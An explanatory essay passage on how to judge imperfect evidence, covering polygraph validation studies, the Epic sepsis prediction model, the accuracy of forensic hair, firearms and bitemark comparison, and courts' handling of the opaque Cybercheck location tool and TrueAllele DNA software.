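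The case against the polygraph field studies is stronger. Researchers studying real suspects need to know who was guilty, and they often rely on confessions. But failing the test can itself lead to a confession, because police press harder or the suspect gives up. Guilty people who pass are less likely to confess, and so less likely to appear in the study.

The National Research Council illustrated this with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test and 100 pass, so the test's true sensitivity is 67%. Suppose that 30% of those who fail confess, but only 10% of those who pass. The researchers will then have 60 confessions from people who failed and 10 from people who passed. If they have no other proof of guilt, they will conclude that the test caught 60 of 70 guilty people, or 86%. On the same assumptions about confessions, a test that really caught 80% would seem to catch 92%.

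*The Validity and Reliability of Polygraph Testing* (1997), a compendium in the American Polygraph Association's journal, gives an average accuracy of 98% across 12 studies of 2,174 field examinations. If the researchers learned the truth mainly from confessions, a considerably less accurate test could have produced that figure.

Examiners' expectations can have a similar effect. Examiners usually know something about the case before the test begins, and one who expects guilt may run the session in a way that makes the person react. Having someone who doesn't know the case score the charts later does not remove this bias, because the reactions are already in the recording.

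The committee found no tendency for better studies to report lower accuracy. This is harder to fit with its view, since better studies should report lower figures if poor methods inflate them. The committee also found no difference by source of funding. However, only 18% of the 57 studies scored well for internal validity, so there were few good studies to compare with the rest.

### The Epic sepsis model

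Sepsis is a severe response to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells medical records software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The company reported an accuracy index between 0.76 and 0.83.

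HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) describes an external validation by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations there and found an area under the ROC curve of only 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis. About 7% of all the hospitalisations involved sepsis, so an alert less than doubled the odds. These figures also imply that the model raised no alert for about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

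The low base rate is only part of the explanation. At this base rate, 27% of the alarms from a sepsis test with the same error rates as the hypothetical polygraph in the spy example would have been correct.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each determined which patients had sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

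Singh thought Epic had built a model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. As with confessions, the supposed truth depended partly on what people already suspected. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong by its own definition. But a hospital wants to find the patients whose sepsis its doctors have not yet noticed, and Epic's figures did not show how well the model would do that.

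Low results also appeared outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and estimated an index of 0.65. But results differed greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

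Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different kind of model that hospitals could adjust to their own patients. Epic's own tests gave an index between 0.83 and 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found values from 0.82 to 0.92. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. This time the results supported the developer's figures, and the model scored higher than those figures at two of the sites.

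The new study also shows why a high index does not guarantee that most flagged patients have sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest index, 0.92, but at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 20% of the flagged patients had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the index was 0.85, yet 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

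However, the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. All four health systems had also adjusted the model to their own data, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

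### A weak test as a first filter

A test can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Doctors use mammograms to decide who needs a closer look, and *A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with other Screening and Diagnostic Tools* (2003), in the journal *Polygraph*, compares the polygraph with medical tests of this kind. In the spy example, the low threshold reduces the pool from 10,000 people to 1,606, including eight of the ten spies. The test would save the agency a great deal of work if it could investigate all 1,606 people thoroughly.

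The National Research Council replied that medicine seldom screens for such rare conditions, and that when it does, either the first test is far more accurate than the polygraph or a more accurate follow-up test exists. A woman with a suspicious mammogram can have a biopsy, but there is no comparable follow-up test for someone who fails a polygraph.

The follow-up test would have to be very good. If it had the same error rates as the first test, and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would still fail about 256 of the 1,598 loyal employees, along with six of the eight spies. Repeating the polygraph would probably work less well, because whatever made an honest person react the first time could do so again.

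A detailed investigation could replace a second test, but it is expensive. A higher threshold would reduce the cost, since only 41 people would fail, but eight of the spies would pass and might never be investigated. The National Research Council understood that further inquiry at the Department of Energy almost always cleared people who had failed, unless they had admitted something. With so few spies among those who failed, this would happen whether or not the inquiries were any good, so it does not show that the inquiries would have caught a spy.

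The committee did not entirely reject the polygraph as a filter, but advised that if agencies used it to screen staff, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and should not by itself affect anyone's job. It also saw good theoretical reasons to combine several kinds of screening, but found no serious research on how to do it.

Hospitals are in a better position, because a nurse or doctor can examine a patient after an alert and order more tests. At the threshold that Wong and colleagues used, staff would have to assess four to eight alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis during the patient's stay, and 21 to 35 for each one that correctly predicted it within 12 hours.

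## Overstated certainty in forensic comparison

Investigators can use a weak test to decide where to look next, but a jury has to reach a verdict on the evidence it hears, so how an expert describes a result in court matters a great deal. In forensic comparison, an examiner judges whether a trace from a crime scene, such as a hair, a bullet or a fingerprint, came from a particular person or object. Several comparison methods provide real information, but examiners often presented them as near proof. Nobody has shown that another method, bitemark comparison, works at all.

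### Microscopic hair comparison

*Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) divides hair comparison into two steps. First, an examiner uses a microscope to compare more than 20 features of a hair from the crime scene with those of about 50 hairs from the suspect, and calls the hairs consistent if the features agree. The examiner must then explain what that consistency means.

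In microscopic hair comparison, hairs from the same head differ, so examiners sometimes compare the crime-scene hair with the range of features across the whole sample, which makes agreement easier to find. Nobody knows how many people share a given set of features. Examiners know that red hair is rarer than black hair, but they have little to go on beyond such everyday knowledge. *Microscopic Hair Comparison and the Sociology of Science*, published in *Contexts*, cites the National Research Council's 2009 finding that no accepted statistics existed on how common particular hair features are. When an examiner says that a hair "could be" the defendant's, anywhere from ten to ten million people might have such hair.

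Early research that seemed to show false matches were extremely rare had two weaknesses. In a 1974 study by the hair researcher Barry Gaudette, the examiner failed to distinguish only nine of about 370,000 pairs of hairs. But as PCAST explains, the examiner knew that every pair came from two different people and so had a reason to keep looking for differences. The study also did not test whether the examiner could match hairs from the same person, and an examiner who hardly ever declares a match will make few false ones. When two scientists at the Canadian national police laboratory tested matching in 1990, their two examiners both recognised only two of the 15 pairs that should have matched.

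Gaudette's 1978 follow-up produced less favorable results. Three trainees each compared one hair with 100 hairs from 100 people. They declared six matches, and three were wrong. The false positive rate across all 300 comparisons was only about 1%, but half of the declared matches were false because nearly all the hairs came from the wrong person. The US Department of Justice still cited these studies in 2016 as evidence that hair comparison was valid and reliable. It also undercounted the trainees' errors, apparently because the original paper described more experienced examiners persuading one trainee to reverse some of them.

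In *Correlation of Microscopic and Mitochondrial DNA Hair Comparisons*, Houck and Budowle (2002) used mitochondrial DNA to check 170 hair examinations from FBI Laboratory casework. The FBI's examiners had found 80 of the hairs consistent with a known sample. In nine of those 80 cases (11%), the DNA showed that the hairs came from different people.

The 11% is the share of declared matches that were wrong, so the positive predictive value was at most 89%. It may have been lower, because maternal relatives share mitochondrial DNA and the test cannot identify one person with certainty. The 11% is not a false positive rate, which would also require the number of hairs from different people that examiners correctly told apart, and the study does not report that number.

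Even the 89% figure may reflect how well police chose suspects more than how well microscopy identifies hairs. If, hypothetically, 80% of the hairs came from the suspects, a match would have raised the probability from 80% to 89% at most. Houck and Budowle stressed that DNA excluded "only" nine of the matches and concluded that the two methods complement each other. That is a fair argument for using both methods, but it does not justify presenting a microscopic match alone to a jury as strong evidence.

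Some defenders of hair comparison argue that the nine cases were not errors. A presentation on the National Academies website compares them with blood typing. If a suspect and a bloodstain are both type A, the typing is correct even if DNA later rules the suspect out. An examiner can likewise be right that two hairs look the same even though they came from different people. But an analyst can tell a jury roughly how many people have type A blood, and a hair examiner has no such figure. PCAST called a similar argument from the Justice Department "disingenuous", because prosecutors present a match to persuade the jury that the hair came from the defendant.

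### What FBI examiners told juries

At Donald Gates's trial in 1982, an FBI analyst testified that Gates's hairs were "microscopically indistinguishable" from hairs on the victim's body. Gates was exonerated in 2009. After three men convicted partly on FBI hair testimony were exonerated, the FBI and the Justice Department agreed in 2012 to review old cases. They worked with the Innocence Project, which helps wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

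The review covered cases from before 2000, when the FBI began routine mitochondrial DNA testing of hair. The four organisations first agreed on what a hair comparison could support. FBI scientists and lawyers then tested the standard on 12 transcripts and wrote guidance for classifying the rest.

Forensic hair examiners overstated their certainty in three ways. Some said or implied that a hair came from the defendant and nobody else. Some gave a probability or called a match rare, although nobody knew how many people had similar hair. Others cited the number of hairs they or their laboratory had examined, as if this showed that the match was correct. Wisconsin Watch points out that analysts cannot memorise every hair they have seen, and that there was no database of hair profiles to search.

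The appeal to experience had drawn criticism long before the review. In 1985 the forensic scientist Peter DeForest complained about experts who wrote in their reports only that two hairs could have a common origin, but added in court that they had examined thousands of hairs and never found two from different people that were alike.

The first results came out in April 2015, in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015). The FBI had reviewed about 500 of the nearly 3,000 cases the government had identified. In 268 of these 500, prosecutors had used an examiner's trial testimony against the defendant, and the FBI found erroneous statements in 257, or 96%. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or in laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and the review found errors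 in 33 of their cases. Nine of those sentenced to death had already been executed, and five had died of other causes on death row.

An erroneous statement does not by itself show that a conviction was wrongful. The hair may have come from the defendant even if the expert exaggerated, and other evidence may have proved guilt. The 96% figure also does not measure how often examiners matched the wrong hair, and Cole and colleagues note that it is compatible with any false positive rate from 0% to 100%. Slate's headline that the FBI had "faked an entire field of forensic science" went well beyond the evidence.

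In *Ultracrepidarianism in Forensic Science*, Kaye (2015) thought that a hair match was at least slightly informative, and doubted whether the review had measured even overstatement properly, because some of the FBI's classifications seemed questionable. Outsiders could not check those classifications as of 2023, because the FBI had not published the transcripts, the case names or the number of errors of each kind. The review is strong evidence that overstatement was widespread, since the FBI had little reason to exaggerate its own failings, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

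By 2018 the FBI had found errors in 93% of the 484 transcripts it had reviewed, but in only half of 1,729 written reports. Cole and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that examiners in court wanted to help win the case. They also mention other possibilities, such as that testimony is longer than a report and so leaves more room for mistakes. The reports may also have come largely from cases that ended in guilty pleas, so the comparison does not show how an examiner's account of the same finding changed between report and testimony. Barnett (2016) proposed limiting experts in court to the conclusions in a written report that both sides had seen before the trial. This might have prevented many of the worst statements, though half of the reports contained errors too.

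Even careful reporting might not have prevented wrongful convictions. Cole and colleagues examined 125 people who were convicted partly on hair comparison and later exonerated. Most of the examiners worked for state or local laboratories, and in 61% of the non-FBI cases in which a hair pointed to the defendant, their evidence met the FBI's standard for "appropriate" wording. At Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial, for example, a state examiner said that a hair on Avery's shirt was "consistent" with the victim's. She conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another and that she could give no probability, but the jury wrongly convicted him.

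Cole and colleagues conclude that appropriate testimony was just as damaging as erroneous testimony, but their sample cannot show how often either kind of wording changed a verdict, because every case in it ended in a wrongful conviction and most included other evidence. The sample does show that cautious wording does not always prevent a wrongful conviction. An examiner can truthfully say that a hair is "consistent with" the defendant's whether one person in a million or half the town could have left it.

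### Testing an examiner's judgement

An examiner needs a measured error rate to give a jury something better than "consistent with". Fingerprint and firearms examiners decide which features to compare and how much similarity is enough, so the rate has to come from a black-box study, in which researchers know the correct answers because they fired the guns or took the prints themselves. Ordinary casework cannot supply the rate because examiners seldom find out whether they were right. Jeff Kukucka, a legal psychologist, told Undark (2026) that accuracy is very hard to measure in real cases "because we don't know what the true state of affairs is."

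Some older firearms studies were poorly designed because the right gun was always among the options, so an examiner could be correct just by choosing the closest one. PCAST found that studies of this kind underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than 100-fold. A good study uses many separate comparisons, including some in which the samples do not match. It also uses guns of the same make, because different makes leave marks that are much easier to tell apart.

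PCAST found only one firearms study with a suitable design. In that study, the Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory with no ties to a crime laboratory, gave examiners 2,178 comparisons in which the ammunition came from different guns. The examiners correctly ruled out a match in 1,421, wrongly declared a match in 22 and were inconclusive in 735. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers and reported an error rate of 1 in 66, which could plausibly be as high as 1 in 46. The rate falls to 1 in 99 if inconclusive answers count as acceptable and rises to 35% if they count as failures.

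PCAST's choice seems the most useful for juries, which usually hear about matches, not inconclusive results. But, as with the polygraph, leaving out inconclusive results can make examiners look more accurate than they are. *The Neglected Error* (2024) objects that PCAST's table gave only false positives. Wrongly ruling out a gun can also do harm, by clearing a guilty person or turning suspicion on someone else.

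| Method | PCAST's verdict in 2016 | False positives in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Foundationally valid | 1 in 604 in one study, 1 in 24 in another |
| Firearms | Short of the standard, with only one suitable study | 1 in 66 |
| Bitemarks | Far from the standard, with no suitable study | Typically more than 1 in 10 |

PCAST based its verdicts on whether more than one sound study had measured a method's accuracy, so the verdicts do not rank the methods by accuracy. Fingerprint analysis passed and firearms analysis did not, although the fingerprint error rate in one study was higher than the firearms error rate. PCAST also thought the fingerprint error rate would surprise jurors, because examiners had long called the method infallible.

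Fingerprint examiners' expectations can also influence their judgments. FBI scientists showed that examiners often change the features they have marked on a crime-scene print after seeing the suspect's print. After a terrorist bombing in Spain, the FBI's examiners linked the wrong man to a print. An international committee found in 2005 that confirmation bias had contributed to the mistake. PCAST therefore wanted examiners to record their analysis of the crime-scene print before looking at any other print.

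Bitemark comparison has much deeper problems. It assumes that people's front teeth differ substantially and that skin records the differences reliably. PCAST found that examiners could not even agree on whether an injury was a human bite. Some practitioners worried that losing bitemark evidence would make it harder to convict defendants, but PCAST replied that this was a reason to develop valid methods rather than admit invalid ones. It thought bitemark comparison was unlikely to become valid and advised against spending much money on developing it. A 2023 review by the US standards agency NIST similarly found that the data did not support the method's main assumptions.

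The evidence on firearms has grown since 2016. In a black-box study by NIST and the research organisation Noblis, 49 practising examiners made 3,156 comparisons of bullets that varied in quality and ammunition type. NIST and Noblis then had firearms experts examine the bullet sets that caused the most errors and recommend changes to the profession. If PCAST's main objection was the lack of a second study, newer work may have answered it.

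Critics now focus on how researchers conduct the studies. Undark describes a 2025 analysis that faulted firearms research over blinding, which means withholding information that could bias participants. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) addresses missing data. If examiners tend to skip the hardest comparisons, a study will overstate their accuracy. Neither criticism shows that firearms examiners are often wrong, but both make the measured error rates less certain. NIST is preparing its own assessment but had not published even a draft by May 2026, according to its *Firearm Examination* page.

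### Objections to PCAST's criteria

The US prosecutors' association NDAA (2016) accused PCAST of bias, arguing that PCAST wanted independent bodies to carry out validation studies even though some of its own members had a stake in the outcome. The demand for consistency is fair, but it does little to defend the methods, because anyone can check PCAST's verdicts against the studies it cites.

On the day PCAST published its report, the Justice Department said that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet its criteria, and that this discredited the report as a thorough evaluation. PCAST asked the department and others to name the missing studies. It received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already read. In December 2016 the department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer. PCAST (2017) reported in an addendum that none of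 the responses contained a suitable new black-box study of firearms or any study that established the validity of bitemark comparison.

Many forensic organisations questioned whether black-box studies were necessary, pointing to research on how much fingerprints or shoes vary and to examiners' experience, training and certification. PCAST valued all of these but said that none could show how often examiners are right. Even if no two shoes wear in exactly the same way, an examiner looking at a smudged print might still choose the wrong shoe. In one theoretical model, the chance that two shoes share three identifying marks was 1 in 683 billion, but its author had not tested the model's assumptions about the marks.

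A committee of fingerprint specialists compared forensic science with medicine, where doctors often rely on judgement when evidence is lacking. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, whereas the law requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. This reply is persuasive for trials, but police looking for a suspect are in a position more like the doctor's. PCAST did not apply its criteria to investigations.

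The committee also worried that demand for black-box studies would take money from research into more objective methods, such as software that compares prints. PCAST largely agreed for methods that had already passed such studies. For methods that had not, it said examiners must either test their judgement or stop basing testimony on it while they developed something better.

Firearms specialists defended the older studies in which examiners sort a set of bullets or cartridge cases, because real examinations often begin that way. PCAST accepted that some of these designs were less flawed than others, but examiners in court usually claim to have linked ammunition to one gun, which is a different task from sorting. Stephen Bunch, who helped run one of the sorting studies, agreed that the design was a problem and recalculated his results to allow for it. With only eight examiners, his study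 could not rule out a false positive rate as high as 4.3%, about twice the upper limit from the Ames study.

Hair specialists conceded that nobody knew their method's error rate but denied that this made it any less scientific. PCAST considered the error rate the central issue. That seems right, at least when an examiner wants a jury to give weight to a match. The specialists had good evidence that hair varies between people, but a jury needs to know how often an examiner confuses one person's hair with another's.

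### Measurement and wording

Bullet-lead comparison can produce unsupported claims even when the measurements are accurate. A laboratory can correctly report that the lead in two bullets is alike in composition, and FBI examiners used such results to connect a bullet from a crime scene with bullets belonging to a suspect. But manufacturers can make a great many bullets from one batch of lead, so even a very precise comparison means little unless examiners know how many similar bullets exist and where they went. In 2004, a National Research Council report commissioned by the FBI found too little research to support a definitive connection between two bullets on this basis.

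Hair examiners, too, often made observations that were more defensible than their testimony. An examiner could be right that two hairs looked alike but wrong to say that they came from the same person. Similarly, a firearms examiner could find real similarities but be wrong to claim a zero error rate. But bitemark examiners disagree about what they are looking at, so no rewording would make their conclusions valid.

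Making an overstated result vaguer is not enough to correct it. The Justice Department's 2016 proposed guidelines would have barred hair examiners from stating the statistical weight of a match. This would have stopped examiners from inventing probabilities, but PCAST objected that it would also keep real error rates from the jury. NIST says that many forensic laboratories still report only the examiner's opinion, without saying how well the method performed on samples like those in the case.

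A hair examiner could instead tell a jury that the two hairs look alike, that an unknown number of other people have similar hair, and that DNA contradicted about one in nine such matches in a study of FBI cases. The examiner would need to explain that the last figure depends on how often the police already had the right person. Jurors would at least know that a match can be wrong and roughly how often that has happened.

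## AI evidence that outsiders could not test

Police used an AI tool called Cybercheck to place suspects at crime scenes, but outsiders had almost no way to test it. Its maker, the Canadian company Global Intelligence, refused to give the software to defence experts, and the software did not keep the data behind its results. By contrast, researchers could check the FBI's hair matches years later because the hairs still existed and contained DNA. Nobody outside Global Intelligence knows how often Cybercheck was right. It may have helped in some cases, but police and courts had little besides the company's word that it worked.

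### Placing suspects from public data

Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) describes how the company said its system worked. An investigator entered basic details of a case on a website, and more than 700 algorithms searched public information online to build a "cyber profile" of a person from names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. The system then looked for wireless devices that the profile had contacted, and reported that the person had been near one of them at a certain time, sometimes years earlier. Adam Mosher, the company's founder, testified that the whole process was automatic. Police needed no warrant, because the data were supposedly public, and paid as little as $309 a case.

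Mosher has said the tool is over 90% accurate, according to an NBC News report in the AI Incident Database (2024). He testified in November 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches since 2017. A 2023 New York court decision, citing prosecutors, gave lower figures, with nearly 300 agencies in 40 states using the tool in nearly 8,000 cases. Several searches per case could explain why there were fewer cases than searches, but the difference in the number of agencies is harder to explain.

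Wired found 13 cases in which prosecutors planned to use Cybercheck reports at trial. Courts admitted the reports in the murder trials of Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black in Akron, Ohio. The defence did not challenge the reports in either trial, and both men were convicted. Black received a life sentence with a chance of parole after 18 years (Summit County Prosecutor's Office, *Akron Teen Sentenced to LIFE IN PRISON for Murder*, 2022). Brad Gessner, the prosecutor's chief counsel, said that in the cases that went to trial, detectives had also found some of what Cybercheck found. Both men might therefore have been convicted without the reports.

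### Doubts about the data

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation where Mosher had taken courses, reviewed Cybercheck reports and Mosher's testimony with a team of researchers. Lee explained that learning when a phone contacted a Wi-Fi network requires intercepting the signal or having access to the phone or the network's logs. None of these is public, and Lee said such access requires a search warrant.

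Global Intelligence told Wired there was "no specific single source of information" about these contacts. It also said analysts working with the police reproduced its findings by hand, and Mosher testified that any skilled investigator could do the same. But forensic experts for two men accused of a fatal robbery in Akron could not find the social media accounts that Cybercheck cited. In a Texas murder case, Cybercheck's report relied on a wireless printer that nobody could later find. In Aurora, Colorado, another report relied on a router supposedly at the home of someone who had lived there for over 20 years and never had a router by that name.

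The case of Phillip Mendoza came close to being an accidental test of Cybercheck. Akron police suspected him of shooting a small child on 2 August 2020, but warrants served on Google and a phone company had not placed him at the scene. A police employee then apparently entered the wrong date, and Cybercheck placed him there on 20 August with "93.13 percent accuracy". The company later produced a second report that corrected the date and changed nothing else, including the time of day, the network devices and the accuracy figure.

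The company stands by both reports, saying it is not uncommon to find the same profile and device at a location on another date. Mendoza could have visited the street twice, and nobody has established where he was on 20 August. But the company's explanation requires him to have contacted the same devices at the same time of day on both dates. A simpler explanation is that the result did not depend on the date. Mendoza later pleaded guilty, so the second report may have been right about where he was. But police had asked about him by name, so a tool that merely confirmed their suspicion would have given the same result.

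### What the accuracy figures measured

A figure such as 93.13% could cover different steps in Cybercheck's reasoning. Cybercheck had to establish that an email address belonged to the suspect, that a phone belonged to the same person, that the phone had contacted a particular router, and that the suspect was carrying the phone at the time. If these four steps were independent and each was 93% certain, the whole conclusion would be only about 75% certain. Mosher testified that Cybercheck does not record how it calculates the figure, so a defendant could not find out which steps the figure covered.

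Mosher also told the jury in Black's trial that Cybercheck had run about 2,900 location searches since January 2021 and had been wrong in only one, which would make it 99.97% accurate. That is hard to reconcile with the scores in individual cases, which were 93.13% for Mendoza, 97.25% in Texas and 98.2% in the Akron robbery. If these scores were typical and meant the probability that the person had been at the stated place, the company should have expected about 50 to 200 errors.

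Verifying the one-error figure also requires knowing where the suspects actually were. Officers can check a real-time location by going there, but about 1,900 of the searches were for past locations, and police often ran those because they had no other record of where the suspect had been. If the company counted a search as correct unless a customer complained, it would have missed many errors. Agreement with the detectives' theory would also be a poor test, since the detectives supplied the details of the case.

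The only accuracy figures came from the company. Mosher testified in two Akron cases that nobody had peer-reviewed the software, then testified in a third that the University of Saskatchewan had. The document he produced as proof was apparently an instruction manual. The university said it had held a research contract with the company but had neither helped create the document nor submitted the research for peer review.

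### Courts and customers

A New York judge barred Cybercheck evidence in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. In Ohio, a judge excluded it from Javion Rankin's murder case after Mosher refused to disclose the method, and judges in three other defendants' cases ruled that the defence must have access to the source code. An appeals court ruled in September 2024 that a trial court had been wrong to exclude the reports, but its reasons were unrelated to whether the technology worked. In a Daubert hearing, a judge considers whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Wired found only one such hearing on Cybercheck, in the Texas case, and it was never finished because the prosecutor withdrew the report halfway through, before the defence could question Mosher. Prosecutors in Akron's county withdrew Cybercheck evidence from Mendoza's case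 two days before a similar hearing, and later from three other cases.

Some police customers had already lost confidence in the tool. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation submitted more than a dozen cases under a $30,000 trial contract, received no results for many of them, and decided not to buy again. An email provider told the bureau that an address in one report had never existed. A sheriff's office in Washington state stopped using the tool after getting little information from it and doubting its accuracy. A Mississippi analyst said the tool's suspects in a missing-child case were "completely false". But police in Aurora called it beneficial in two of five cases.

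Mosher's testimony was the main evidence for the tool, so his credibility mattered. He told a Colorado court that he had been an expert witness in two Canadian cases, but Canadian prosecutors said he had not testified in one and nobody had been charged in the other. Colorado prosecutors then dropped their case, without giving a reason in the court filing. The company did not dispute that Mosher had made the claim, and said other prosecutors saw it as a "lost-in-translation issue". The Summit County Sheriff's Office, which covers Akron, confirmed in 2024 that it was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath, but no outcome appears to be public.

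The two murder convictions appear to stand. An Ohio appeals court affirmed both, in opinions by Judge Flagg Lanzinger in *State v. Mahdi* (2023) and *State v. Black* (2024). Both rulings came before most of the public scrutiny of Cybercheck.

### DNA software

State police cited Cybercheck in 2023 when they charged Edward Holley, a New York man, with murdering his former girlfriend, Megan McDonald, in 2003. Gomez (2024) reported in *News 12 uncovers 'questionable' AI evidence used by state police* that an investigator and Mosher knew local prosecutors had concerns about the Cybercheck evidence. The special prosecutor said she had not relied on that evidence. She relied partly on TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program whose maker, Cybergenetics, also keeps its source code secret.

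A sample from a phone or a car seat often contains a mixture of several people's DNA, in amounts too small for a laboratory to separate them cleanly. TrueAllele considers many possible combinations of genetic profiles and calculates a likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person did instead

Cybergenetics' *People of New York v Edward Holley, Sr* gives likelihood ratios of 53.3 for McDonald's phone and 23.8 for her car seat. If other evidence put the probability that Holley had contributed to the phone sample at 50%, a ratio of 53.3 would raise it to about 98%. If that probability started at 1 in 1,000, the same ratio would raise it to only about 5%. The ratio does not mean that Holley was 53 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. Even if the DNA was his, he might have left it innocently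 while he and McDonald were a couple.

Unlike Cybercheck, TrueAllele has been tested many times on samples whose contributors the researchers knew. In *The People v. John Wakefield* (2022), Chief Judge DiFiore upheld a finding that scientists in the field generally accept its method. Judge Kim followed that decision in *The People of the State of New York v. Edward Holley* (2025) and admitted the evidence without a new hearing. Kim cited about 25 validation studies, including four that laboratories had conducted independently. The studies showed accurate results with as little as 15.6 trillionths of a gram of DNA, and one scientist's studies included mixtures from up to four people. Holley's lawyers argued that the samples in his case were too small and complex, but the smaller one contained 210 trillionths of a gram. The court could compare the case with the range measured in the studies,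 which it could not have done for Cybercheck.

The first jury could not agree, and a second acquitted Holley in March 2026. *Not guilty verdict* (Nandy, 2026) quotes the foreperson, who said the DNA evidence "was there but it was weak". Cybergenetics' own witness had called the match statistic low. A Cybercheck report giving 93% or more might have sounded much stronger, although nobody could say what the figure meant. Holley had spent more than two years in custody. *Edward Holley accuses NYSP of misconduct, plans lawsuit after acquittal* (Gomez, 2026) reports that he plans to sue the county and has filed a claim accusing state police investigators of misconduct. The county says the claim has no merit, and the state police declined to comment.

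### The dispute over TrueAllele's source code

Courts disagree about whether defendants should see TrueAllele's code. In 2019 a New York appeals court upheld a refusal to disclose it, according to Cybergenetics. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure to the defence under a protective order, which limits who can see the material and how they can use it.

In asking the New Jersey court to reconsider, prosecutors argued that scientists find errors in DNA software by testing it, not by reading its code (Elson, *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, 2021). The brief cites a 2020 paper whose authors, including developers of the rival program STRmix, knew of no documented case in which code review had found a coding error. They had found errors in two open-source programs through testing, even though anyone could read the code. An international commission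 on forensic genetics likewise advised in 2016 that rigorous validation should reveal mistakes and that courts would gain little from examining code.

This is good evidence that testing should come first, but it does not show that code review is useless. Few outsiders have had the chance to review proprietary programs, so a lack of documented discoveries proves little. The two methods can also work together. In the brief's own example, testing revealed an undocumented routine in FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner developed, and a review of the code then confirmed it. The brief calls the routine minor and says that FST remained valid.

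The brief also compares validating DNA software with using Microsoft Word, where people can see whether their keystrokes become the right words. The comparison works for laboratory tests with known samples, but in a criminal case nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a wrong likelihood ratio can look as plausible as a correct one.

The New Jersey court was also concerned that TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of seven peer-reviewed papers on it and advised on the seventh. Prosecutors replied that Perlin had co-authors and that peer review exposes research to criticism. That is true, but reviewers normally judge a paper without running the software, so the independent laboratory studies are stronger evidence. New York's highest court had a similar worry about FST, because the same office was its only developer and only user. The court called this "an invitation to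 bias", according to the New York Appellate Digest.

### Secrecy, and what would help

A company has a legitimate reason to keep its code from competitors, because a rival could copy in days a program that may have taken years to develop. Without some protection, the company might not develop the program at all. Laboratories can also validate software without reading its code, as they have with TrueAllele. But a protective order can let a defendant's expert examine the code while keeping it from competitors. Trade secrecy is a still weaker reason to refuse outside tests or discard records, because neither a test nor a record has to reveal how the program works.

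Outsiders who have a program's source code can check whether it does what its maker says. Mosher testified that Cybercheck had a million lines of code. Donald Malarcik, Mendoza's lawyer, said experts in another case saw only a couple of hundred lines, which searched public websites. The company did not respond to Wired's questions about this, and the experts may not have received the whole program. But even the complete code could not show how often Cybercheck was right, because its results would also depend on the data it found.

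Outsiders can measure Cybercheck's accuracy without the company revealing any code. Researchers could recruit volunteers whose phones had recorded their movements for a year, and run Cybercheck queries on whether each person had been at certain places at certain times. Half of the queries would name times when the volunteer was somewhere else. A few hundred results would give a rough sensitivity and false positive rate. The researchers would need to withhold the true locations from the company, and to repeat the test after any major change to the software. A good result would still not show that police had entered the right date in a particular case.

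Only records of each run could show what happened in a particular case. They would have let Mendoza's lawyer see which data placed him on the street and whether those data were dated. They can also show how many attempts an analyst made. Cybergenetics screened more than 20 items in the McDonald case, and a News 12 report gives an error rate of 1 in 400 for the phone result. If that means an innocent person had a 1-in-400 chance of matching each item, and the chances were independent, the chance of matching at least one of 20 would be about 5%. Holley matched two, which is harder to explain by coincidence, but a jury can't judge that without knowing the number of attempts. As with other casework, though, the records could not provide an error rate.

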